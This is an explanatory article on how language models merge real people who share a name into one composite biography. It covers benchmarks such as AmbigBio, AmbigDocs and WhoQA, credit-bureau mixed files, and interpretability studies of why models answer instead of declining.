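# When AI models merge different real people into one

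## What it means to merge two people

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages, sometimes write about two or more real people as if they were one person. Suppose two women are named Helen Marsh. One grew up in Hull, studied gannets on the Yorkshire coast and died in 1994. The other is a judge in Toronto. Someone asks a chatbot for a biography of Helen Marsh and gets this: "Helen Marsh grew up in Hull. She spent her twenties studying gannets on the Yorkshire coast. In 2009 she became a judge in Toronto, where she still hears cases." Each sentence is true of one of the women, but neither has led the life described, and a reader who knew nothing about them would see no sign of the error.

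Marsh is invented, but real output looks much the same. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reproduces a biography of Dick Hanley, written by Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat, that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a different Dick Hanley, from American football. Another example in the paper starts by describing John Hemming, the Vancouver-born historian of the Incas, then gives him somebody else's physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford.

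### Conflation and its neighbours

Conflation is the error of assigning to one real person something that is true of another. The result is a composite identity, a person made of parts from two or more people. Chiang and Lee give a workable test for this, which compares the number of people a reader with no outside knowledge would pick out of a passage with the number of real people its facts came from. If the reader sees one person and the facts came from several, the passage has merged them. A passage may therefore cover two namesakes (people with the same or nearly the same name) without conflating them. One biography in their collection describes Joseph F. Smith, the Mormon church president born in 1838, and then Joseph F. Smith, a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920, and a reader would see that they are two different men.

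*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), a test built from documents about different things with the same name, uses a related category called the "merged answer". In one example, a model must say where "Judge Day" was born using documents about three judges, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A merged answer gives several of the birthplaces without attaching each to a full name. Lee and colleagues consider this the most problematic kind of answer, worse than leaving a judge out or declining to reply, because it can mislead.

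A fabrication is a false statement that is true of nobody. Crediting Marsh with a medal that does not exist would have been a fabrication. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example, in which a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of the researcher Adam Kalai's dissertation and gave three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot also gave three wrong dates for his birthday, which are harder to classify because every date is somebody's birthday. An error therefore counts as conflation only if the detail plausibly came from an identifiable second person, not if it matches someone by accident.

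A model can also get a fact wrong about the right person, for example by moving the Toronto judge's appointment to 2008 without drawing on a second Marsh. This kind of error is hard to distinguish from fabrication, but the distinction matters little here. Deliberate composites are easier to exclude. A novelist who bases a detective on two policemen she knew combines real people on purpose, and her readers know that the detective does not exist.

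Researchers usually call all the accidental errors "hallucinations". *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting them, defines hallucination as output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the material supplied, and divides it into 11 fine-grained categories. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist however one changes the prompt or the random settings, and suggests that the model lacks the needed knowledge or can't access it. This definition doesn't consider whether the false detail is true of someone else, so an error that attributes one person's crime to another may or may not count as confabulation.

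This distinction affects how to read an error count. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared the names a model gave to speakers in meeting transcripts with those a research assistant gave. Where the two named different people, the model's name appeared elsewhere in the same transcript in 86% of cases, so the model had mostly put a real speaker's name on the wrong passage. Some of the other disagreements were hardly errors. In 85 cases the assistant had recorded only a surname where the model gave a full name, and in 56 of those the rest of the name appears verbatim in the transcript.

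### How a model writes about a person

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". A program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. Choosing words from the probabilities is called decoding. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

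The probabilities come from pretraining, when developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model learns facts the same way it learns grammar. For example, after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes a likely next word, followed by "Darwin".

No step in this procedure looks up a person. After "Dick Hanley was born in", the probabilities for the next word can reflect text about either Hanley. The phrase "the swimmer Dick Hanley" ought to shift them towards the right man, because it gives the model much more information than the bare name. Each new sentence becomes part of the context for the next, so one detail from the wrong man's life may make others more likely.

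Pretraining text also isn't labeled true or false, as OpenAI points out. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but a birthday is arbitrary, so the model can't infer one that rarely appears in the training text. Tests that count only right answers add to the problem by rewarding a guess over "I don't know". On one such test, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. Their shares of right answers were almost the same. The incentive to guess presumably extends to which person a question is about, since asking "Which Helen Marsh?" earns no marks either.

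So far, the model has answered from what it learned in training. With retrieval, a search step first fetches documents and places them in the prompt, and the model then writes its answer token by token as before. Retrieval can supply facts that training missed, and it gives the reader sources to check. It also brings namesakes together in the prompt. Lee and colleagues observe that a single document rarely discusses two things with the same name, but a set of documents fetched by that name often does. Their example is a search for "When is ACL 2024?", which returns documents about a music festival in Austin and a conference on computational linguistics.

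A merger under retrieval can therefore start in the search, if it returns a page about the wrong person, or in the writing, if the model combines details from pages about different people. Lee and colleagues isolate the writing step by supplying the relevant documents to the model. Under recall, there are no retrieved pages to check, and an outsider can seldom establish which training text a detail came from.

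Both stem from the weakness of names as identifiers. Any number of people can share a name, whereas a database gives each person a unique key, such as a customer number. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees the companies that keep credit files. Its *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) reports that the 2010 census found more than 2.4 million Smiths, and that one federal court put the number of David Smiths in the country at over 125,000. The risk is greater for Hispanic people than for non-Hispanic white Americans, because 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans.

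Laboratory studies often avoid the problem of shared names. For *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), researchers invented people using 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, which allows 810 million combinations. They made sure that no two people had the same full name, so each full name identified exactly one person.

### Four routes to a merger

A model may mix up two people because they have the same or a similar name, share only a surname, appear in the same story, or work in the same profession or field. Often more than one of these reasons applies.

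The two Dick Hanleys illustrate the first, as does Jeffery Battle, who sued over a search summary that attributed a stranger's crimes to him. When one person is far better known than others with the same name, models tend to choose the famous one. *Select, Don't Train* (2026), which examined this in the task of matching a mention in a text to an entry in a knowledge base, reports that GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly matched "England" to the country in passages that meant the national football team, although the team was on its list of candidates. The evidence is a hand-read sample of 30 disagreements, and the example doesn't involve a person, but someone little known who shares a celebrity's name is in the same position as the football team.

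A model can merge two people who share only a surname if other evidence also suggests a match. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, used two Claude models to judge whether pairs of similar author names belonged to one researcher, based on paper titles, journals and the surnames of shared co-authors. Both models were highly confident of a match in seven pairs. Six of the pairs were each variants of one person's name. The seventh paired Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim, two people with distinct Korean given names who shared a research laboratory's worth of co-authors. Their shared field contributed as much to the match as their surname. A shared field can also lead to a merger when the names play no part, as in the case of a doctor in Aachen and another professor, who were linked by profession.

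People in the same story appear in the same articles, often in the same sentences, so the text a model learns from places each person's name near the other's actions. James Keene, who also went to court, had informed on the killer with whom a model confused him. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives a less serious example. In a multiple-choice question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois instead of the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. Both women married Henry IV of France. The paper attributes the error to fame, as Marguerite scores 1.00 and Marie 0.356 on a scale based on Wikipedia page views. In tests of 22 models, under conditions set up to make popularity misleading, the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen answer was −0.89. Fame explains why the error went in Marguerite's direction, but the shared husband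 probably explains why she was a plausible answer at all. In this case the model only swapped one queen for another. The error would become a composite if the model went on to describe Marguerite with facts about Marie.

### Credit files, Wikipedia and ORCID

Credit bureaus, which compile files on people's debts and sell reports to lenders and landlords, were mixing people up decades before chatbots did. When a bureau unintentionally combines the records of two or more people, the result is called a mixed file. *What to look for*, a guide for US consumers checking their credit reports, lists common names and similar Social Security numbers, birth dates or addresses among the things that can lead to a mixed file. Senator William Proxmire complained in 1968 of cases where "two individuals with the same names are confused" and one loses credit because of what the other did.

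In *Consumer Credit Reporting*, her testimony to Congress for the non-profit National Consumer Law Center, Wu (2021) blamed mixed credit histories on loose matching, in particular the practice of accepting a match on seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number. One of her examples is James Rennick, who applied for a home loan in 2017 while his wife was dying. He could not get the loan because two credit bureaus had mixed his history with the history of an unrelated man, James Palmer, and listed Rennick as dead.

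The best-known case involved only names. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, sold lenders a service that compared a customer's first and last names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. His credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on the list, and a salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court treated such an alert as marking only a "potential match", so TransUnion had not fully merged two files. The salesman completed the merge by taking Ramirez for the person on the list, much as the reader does in Chiang and Lee's test.

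Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered a harm close to defamation, even though "potential match" was not technically false. The other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files, had no standing to seek damages.

The remedy in credit reporting was to require more identifiers. The CFPB notes that in an earlier case against TransUnion, the company already had information showing that the alert concerned someone else, but its matching procedure did not use it. Since July 2017, the three big bureaus have required any public record in a credit report to include a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a birth date. The CFPB's 2021 opinion declared that any consumer reporting agency that matches records by name alone breaks the law. The bureau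 withdrew that opinion in May 2025 along with 66 other documents, though the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice did not dispute their content. Extra identifiers help only when they differ between the two people. Wu cites a journalist whose file the bureaus kept mixing with that of his twin sister, who has the same birth date.

Wikipedia relies on its editors to distinguish people who share a name. They list the articles on a disambiguation page and can add a label in brackets to a title, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". This covers only people with articles, and it works because an editor has already told them apart and the reader chooses from the list.

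Academic publishing went furthest by giving researchers unique, permanent identifiers, which the non-profit ORCID keeps in a central registry. Clarivate's *Open Researcher and Contributor ID (ORCID)* describes how the identifier links people to their work through the systems that handle manuscripts and grant applications. According to UNT Health Library's *What is ORCID?*, it still identifies the right person when researchers share a name or change theirs, and funders such as the US National Institutes of Health require it. The scheme depends on researchers registering and on publishers passing the identifier along with the paper. Language models, however, learn from ordinary text, where a sentence about a researcher usually includes only the name.

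## Biographies written for 500 shared names

In the main experiment of *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee tested whether language models could write about people with shared names without merging them. Their dataset, AmbigBio, contains 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. On average, 4.6 Wikipedia entries share each name. The prompts included Wikipedia's bracketed labels, which can help a model tell these people apart.

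For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, choosing those that best matched the request "Tell me a bio of" plus the name. On average, the five passages covered about 2.2 different people with that name. The model received the passages with their titles, including bracketed labels, and was told to write a biography of "the person" using only the search results and to cite them. It was also told that some results might be irrelevant, and was given two sample requests with answers that Chiang and Lee wrote.

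The five models, all from 2023, were ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), Meta's Llama-2-chat in two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters), and two other open models, Tulu-v2-13b-dpo and Vicuna-7b.

The words "the person" imply that there is only one, which may have made the models more likely to write a single biography. But a single biography doesn't have to merge different people. One output for the name John Stewart describes only a Northern Irish politician born in 1983. A biography can also cover several namesakes and make clear that they are different people, as the one about the two Joseph F. Smiths does. The Dick Hanley and John Hemming biographies instead present details from different people as if they belonged to one.

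When the passages covered several people but a model wrote about just one, it chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in only 45% to 55% of cases. Fame seems to matter less when the prompt also contains documents about the lesser-known namesakes.

### From FActScore to D-FActScore

To score the biographies, Chiang and Lee started from an existing measure, FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, had proposed splitting a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and counting how many of them a trusted source supports. They chose such small units because one sentence often mixes true and false. In biographies by ChatGPT, 40% of sentences did. For a paragraph $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$, and a source $C$ such as Wikipedia, the score is

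$$\text{FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where $|A_y|$ is the number of facts and the last term is 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other.

The definition assumes that information in the source does not conflict. Min and colleagues considered Wikipedia consistent enough, and it mostly is about any one person. The assumption fails for shared names because an atomic fact identifies its subject only by name. FActScore checks each fact on its own, so it accepts "Dick Hanley died on December 16, 1970" in biographies of both the Hanley from American football and the swimmer, though it is true only of the first.

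Chiang and Lee therefore added two steps and called the result D-FActScore, for "Disambig-FActScore". After splitting the paragraph into atomic facts, the scorer puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they are about the same individual. The scorer then links each group to one real person, the one who fits its facts best, and checks the whole group against that person's Wikipedia page alone. With $N$ groups, where $A_{y,i}$ is the $i$-th group and $C_i^*$ is the page of the person linked to it,

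$$\text{D-FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,]$$

A shortened version of the John Hemming biography, with seven facts, shows the difference:

| Atomic fact | True of | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Hemming is a British historian | the historian | 1 | 1 |
| John Hemming is an explorer | the historian | 1 | 1 |
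| John Hemming was born on January 5, 1935 | the historian | 1 | 1 |
| John Hemming was born in Vancouver | the historian | 1 | 1 |
| John Hemming grew up in England from the age of two months | the historian | 1 | 1 |
| John Hemming went to Clapham Grammar School | a second John Hemming | 1 | 0 |
| John Hemming took a physics degree at Magdalen College, Oxford | a third John Hemming | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7/7 = 100%** | **5/7 = 71%** |

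Each fact has a supporting Wikipedia page, so FActScore is 100%. D-FActScore puts all seven facts in one group because a reader would think they describe one man. The historian's page supports five of them and the other two pages support one each, so the scorer links the group to the historian and rejects the school and the degree, which gives 71%. Chiang and Lee report the same two scores for the full paragraph. If the model had written "another John Hemming went to Clapham Grammar School" and also introduced the physicist separately, the facts would have formed three groups, each with its own page, and D-FActScore would also have been 100%.

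A biography of a man who never existed can still score 71%, because D-FActScore gives credit for every fact about the person who dominates the paragraph, even if the paragraph as a whole is misleading. It also doesn't distinguish facts borrowed from another person from fabricated ones, since the linked page supports neither. The gap between the two scores is the best sign of conflation, because a fabrication normally lowers both scores.

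### What the annotators found

Chiang and Lee hired three fact-checkers through the freelance site Upwork to label 300 paragraphs, 100 each from ChatGPT, Llama-13b-chat and Tulu. They paid two dollars per paragraph, which had 21 atomic facts on average and took three to five minutes to label. The annotators first counted the individuals in the paragraph without looking anything up, then linked each one to a Wikipedia page and checked the facts against it. For comparison, they also checked each fact against any Wikipedia page, as FActScore requires, and noted which real person the fact fitted when read on its own.

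| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | Individuals a reader sees | Real people behind the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per paragraph. Llama almost always wrote what looked like one biography, but its facts came from 1.7 people on average. Chiang and Lee do not give the share of paragraphs that merged people, but the averages imply that it was at most about 70 of Llama's 100 paragraphs, since each merged paragraph includes at least one extra person. The share would be lower if some paragraphs, like Hemming's, drew on three people. ChatGPT wrote about as many people as the search returned, and usually told the reader that they were different.

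Llama is 2.9 points more accurate than Tulu by FActScore but 4.8 points less accurate by D-FActScore. After reading the outputs, Chiang and Lee attributed the reversal to copying. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, so nearly every fact had a page to support it, whichever namesake the page was about. Tulu copied less faithfully and got more individual facts wrong, but it kept the namesakes apart better.

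Two annotators labeled only 10 paragraphs per model, and a single annotator labeled the rest. The two annotators agreed on the number of individuals in 90% to 100% of the paragraphs they both labeled. On the labels for single facts, they agreed 84% of the time for ChatGPT and 85% for Tulu, but only 74% for Llama, the model with the widest gap. A gap of 16 points is probably too large for such disagreements to explain, but the exact figure is uncertain.

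Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 splits and groups the facts and ChatGPT checks them. The program links each group to the person whose retrieved passages support the most facts. On the same 300 paragraphs, its counts of individuals almost exactly matched the annotators' counts, and its D-FActScores for single paragraphs correlated with theirs at 0.75. But it was more lenient, giving Llama a D-FActScore of 86.4 instead of 78.4, which cuts the gap from 16.4 points to 8.9. It also put Tulu slightly ahead of Llama on plain FActScore, so the reversal in the ranking disappeared. The finding that FActScore hides conflation holds up under both methods, but the claim that it ranks the wrong model first depends on a small difference between two models.

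### Why size, examples and citations hardly helped

The automatic scorer made it practical to test all five models on all 500 names. Llama-70b-chat had a D-FActScore of 86.4, compared with 86.0 for Llama-13b-chat, though it has more than five times as many parameters. The larger model separated more individuals per paragraph (1.6 compared with 1.1), but it also included more real people (2.1 compared with 1.6), so the gap between the two counts was 0.5 for both models. Vicuna, the smallest of the five models, scored 87.7.

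Chiang and Lee also varied the two sample requests in the prompt. In one version, the sample names were ambiguous and the sample passages covered several namesakes, which might have taught a model to watch for them. In the other, each sample name belonged to one person. The ambiguous samples raised D-FActScore by 0.8 to 2.8 points for ChatGPT and the two Llamas, but lowered it by 1.7 points for Tulu and 1.2 for Vicuna. The effect was probably weak because every sample answer described one person, so the samples showed a model how to pick one namesake but not how to tell a reader that there were others.

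The model had to cite sources for what it wrote, but the standard measure of citation quality can miss a merged biography. This measure, citation recall, is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages fully support them. Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley gives his birth in one sentence, citing the swimmer's page, and his death in the next, citing the page about the Dick Hanley from American football. Both citations are accurate, so citation recall is 100%, even though the paragraph combines two men. A reader who opened both pages could find the error only by noticing that they are about different people.

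The experiment did not produce a clean example to support this argument about citation recall, because the models' citations were far from perfect. Recall ranged from 55% for Vicuna to 73% for Llama-70b. Still, citation recall had little to do with keeping people apart. ChatGPT was far better than Llama-13b at separating namesakes, although their recall was about the same, at 57% and 58%.

### Checkers that accept the wrong person

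FActScore and similar measures remain in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), for example, rebuilds the original with open-source models. A test in *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) shows how far an automatic checker can go wrong on shared names. Gunjal and Durrett took 726 atomic facts from the annotated AmbigBio paragraphs and gave each to a checking program, along with the Wikipedia documents on all the namesakes. The annotators had rejected about a sixth of these facts, but the program rejected only 22% of those. It accepted the rest because a page on some namesake seemed to support them.

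Gunjal and Durrett then rewrote the facts so that each one identified its subject, as in "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" in place of "Ann Jansson". The program's overall accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. It now caught 39% of the facts that the annotators had rejected, but still accepted most of them.

Developers also use scores of this kind in training, rewarding a model for each fact that a checker can confirm. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods for making models more factual, including one with such a reward. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the model they trained this way called Te Kanawa a New Zealand singer, gave few other details, and suggested that the user might mean Kiri Te Kanawa. It then described the soprano's birth and career. The factuality part of the reward was 0.67, on a scale that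 stops just short of 1, for facts about someone the user had not asked about. The model named the soprano, but if the two had shared a full name, a merged biography could have scored just as high.

When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies only against the subject's own Wikipedia article, the share of supported facts fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. This drop doesn't measure how often the models merged people, because the articles supported only two fifths of the facts that a web search supported, and many of the others may be true of the right person but missing from the article. D-FActScore has a milder form of the same problem, since a true fact about the historian John Hemming counts against the model if it appears only on some other page. This may explain part of ChatGPT's 6.2-point gap, since ChatGPT seemed to merge people only rarely.

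### Questions about George Washington and Senator Grundy

A model can make many errors at once in a biography, and short questions make it easier to see where they start. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) built WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions about people and things that share a name. One question is about George Washington's occupation and comes with documents about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Each question has two to eight different answers, with an average of 3.25, and two annotators checked that the documents contain them.

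All 11 models found the right answer in 92% to 98% of cases when given one document at a time, but did far worse when given the documents on all the namesakes together. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 98% to 84%, GPT-3.5 from 98% to 36%, and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, a Chinese open model, from 96% to 10%. Telling the models about the conflict and showing them examples raised GPT-3.5 to 59% and the Qwen model to 52%, but made little difference to the Llama models, which already tried to list every answer.

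WhoQA counts a reply as correct if it contains all the answers, even if it attaches them to the wrong people. A reply that George Washington was a president, an inventor and a trombonist would pass. The low scores therefore mostly reflect omission. When GPT-3.5 missed every answer, it had nearly always given none, often pointing out that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. The largest Qwen model often gave one person's answer as if there were no others, which could mislead a user but does not conflate different people.

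AmbigDocs, the test that introduced the "merged answer" category, does check whether names and answers match. Lee and colleagues generated its 36,098 questions automatically from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. The questions cover places, songs and temples as well as people. A response is complete if it gives every valid answer with the full name it belongs to, partial if it does so for only some, and ambiguous if it gives a single valid answer without saying which full name it belongs to. The remaining categories are no answer and the merged answer.

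One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. The accompanying documents covered both Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 gave each man his own dates. Llama-2-7b merged them into one person, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

With only the relevant documents in the prompt, all five models merged different people at similar rates: 19% for Mistral-7b, 20% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b, and 23% for Llama-2-13b. The share of complete answers varied much more, from 7% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4. A program sorted the answers by matching words, and it counted any answer that fit no other category as "merged", including one that named one person properly and left another unnamed. A human's sorting of 500 answers agreed closely with the program's, so a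 merging rate of about one in five is reasonably secure.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding sample questions to the prompt, with answers that named each person, unlike the sample answers in the AmbigBio experiment. With two samples, GPT-4's complete answers rose from 39% to 59% and its merged answers fell from 21% to 13%. Mistral-7b, Llama-2-13b and GPT-3.5 improved less, and Llama-2-7b's complete answers fell from 27% to 20%. The merging rates of these four models barely changed.

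As in WhoQA, the models did well with a single document. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards giving an answer together with its full name, they scored between 0.76 and 0.84 with one document and between 0.23 and 0.47 with several. They could read each document but had trouble combining them. This trouble does not seem to come from an inability to tell the names apart internally, at least in the Llama family. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, for names with more than one bearer. In the first layer of Llama-2 7B, the embeddings of "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state were mixed together. By layer 8, once the model had taken in the surrounding words, they were clearly separate. Across the ambiguous names in the test, a measure of separation on which 1 is perfect rose from 0.38 to 0.87.

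### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of AmbigBio on the models of 2025 or 2026, so there is no current figure for how often a leading model merges namesakes in a biography. The closest published test is a rerun of AmbigDocs on models from 2024. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 of its questions, with all the documents in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B gave every right answer and no wrong one on 54% of questions, GPT-4o-mini on 52% and Qwen2.5 72B on 41%. All three scores rose when copies of the model debated the documents. Like WhoQA, this scoring does not require a name beside each answer, so some merged answers may count as correct, and the results are not comparable with the 2024 rates.

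Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when one namesake has more coverage. In 200 questions with two right answers, they kept one document supporting the first answer and increased the number supporting the second from one to three. Llama 3.3's score fell by up to 8%, which they attributed to the model favoring the better-documented answer and dropping the other. A little-known person who shares a name with a celebrity may be left out of the answer more often than merged with the celebrity.

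*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested part of this problem. It gave recent versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT an ambiguous description and the names of two scientists, and asked which scientist the description fitted. When the prompt included no other information about the scientists, error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37% for DeepSeek without its reasoning mode. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate was at most 3.4%, and zero in six of the eight settings. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the two scientists had different names, and choosing between them is easier than writing a paragraph about either.

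*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test on historical people of the Mongol world, includes five pairs in which two different people have exactly the same name. All five models got all five pairs wrong when they saw only the names, which gave them no way to tell the people apart. When they also had evidence from the historical sources, such as dates and family ties, the only failure was one case in which a model declined to decide. Five pairs are too few for a reliable rate. Relying on names alone also causes problems when writing out what a model knows from memory. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that a listing organized only by name conflated 131,990 people, places and other things under 41,275 labels.

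Extra evidence does not always settle whether two names belong to one person. *Beyond coauthorship* gave two Claude models more than the names to go on, but they agreed on only 157 of 372 pairs of authors, or 42%. In 106 of the other pairs, Claude Sonnet decided that the two names belonged to one person while Claude Haiku was unsure. Some developers prefer to settle who is meant before the model reads anything. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects a public figure's work, first checks whether the name is ambiguous so that it does not combine an economist with a basketball coach with the same name.

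## A researcher credited with other people's paper

A model working from memory alone can also merge people with quite different names. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy is a prominent deep learning researcher, but he had no part in that paper, which describes the image-recognition network AlexNet and is one of the best known in the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it at the University of Toronto in 2012.

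The paper exists and has identifiable authors, so the error is conflation. A reader who trusted the answer would believe that Karpathy had written three other people's most famous work.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were more interested in why Haiku answered at all than in the wrong title it gave. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku apologized and said it couldn't confidently name one, and it could have said the same about Karpathy.

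### Declining by default

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, which makes the model hard to understand. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of Haiku, built from 30 million "features". Each feature tends to become active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas or first names. For a given prompt, they traced which features made others more or less active in producing the next word. Because the trace describes the substitute, they then raised or lowered groups of features in Haiku itself and observed how the answer changed.

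Without further training, a language model guesses. The researchers ran Haiku as a plain text-continuer and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Haiku didn't know the name, but it continued with "pickleball".

Anthropic's later training discourages such guesses in conversation. When the researchers put the question about Batkin in chat form, Haiku replied that it was sorry but could find no definitive record of him. In the trace, features related to sport made a sport more likely as the first word, but a stronger group, which the researchers labeled "can't answer", made an apology more likely. Features that are active in almost any chat prompt switch on the "can't answer" group, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group, and they also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

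A familiar name has to switch this default off. When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated another group of features, for known people and known answers. That group suppressed the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

Karpathy's name activated several of the same known-answer features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and this was apparently enough to suppress the model's default refusal to answer. A familiar name can do this even when the model lacks the particular fact. The name Karpathy may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, and the model may still be unable to produce the title of anything he wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit.

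The evidence that these features cause the behavior, and don't merely accompany it, comes from the interventions:

| Question | Change to Haiku | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Known-answer features turned up | It names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Known-answer features turned down | It sometimes replies with a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Unfamiliar-name features turned up | It still does not decline |
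| A paper by Josh Batson | Known-answer features turned up | It makes up an answer, and the effect grows with the strength of the push |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Known-answer features turned down | It eventually declines |

The Karpathy result matters most here because it shows that the wrong answer depended on the known-answer features being active. The third result doesn't fit the account, because if unfamiliar-name features promote declining, turning them up should have made Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The pushes also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

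They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows that one model, now two years old, can make this kind of error, but not how often it does.

### Familiar names in Gemma and Qwen

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found a similar switch a few months earlier in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted the models for details about each, such as when a player was born. They counted a name as "known" if the model got at least two details right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

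They then looked inside the models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For each feature $j$, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

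A feature that came on for 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Such a feature might respond only to basketball, so they ranked features by their worst score across the four types of name. They ran the same search in reverse for unknown names.

The best features were surprisingly general. The one for known names responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the one for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the model's middle layers, where it has already combined the separate tokens of a name.

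To find out whether these features affect behavior, the researchers changed their strength in the chat version of Gemma, a technique called steering. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal state at some point and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction that belongs to a feature, they replaced $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. They tried this on 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature turned up, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every time. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced them a lot. One question was about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The unaltered model declined to answer, and the model with the known-name feature turned up gave him made-up details.

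Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before chat training, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that a model learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, and then learns in chat training to use that distinction for refusals. The features also affect recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads draw more on familiar names, and turning up the unknown-name feature made them draw less even on those.

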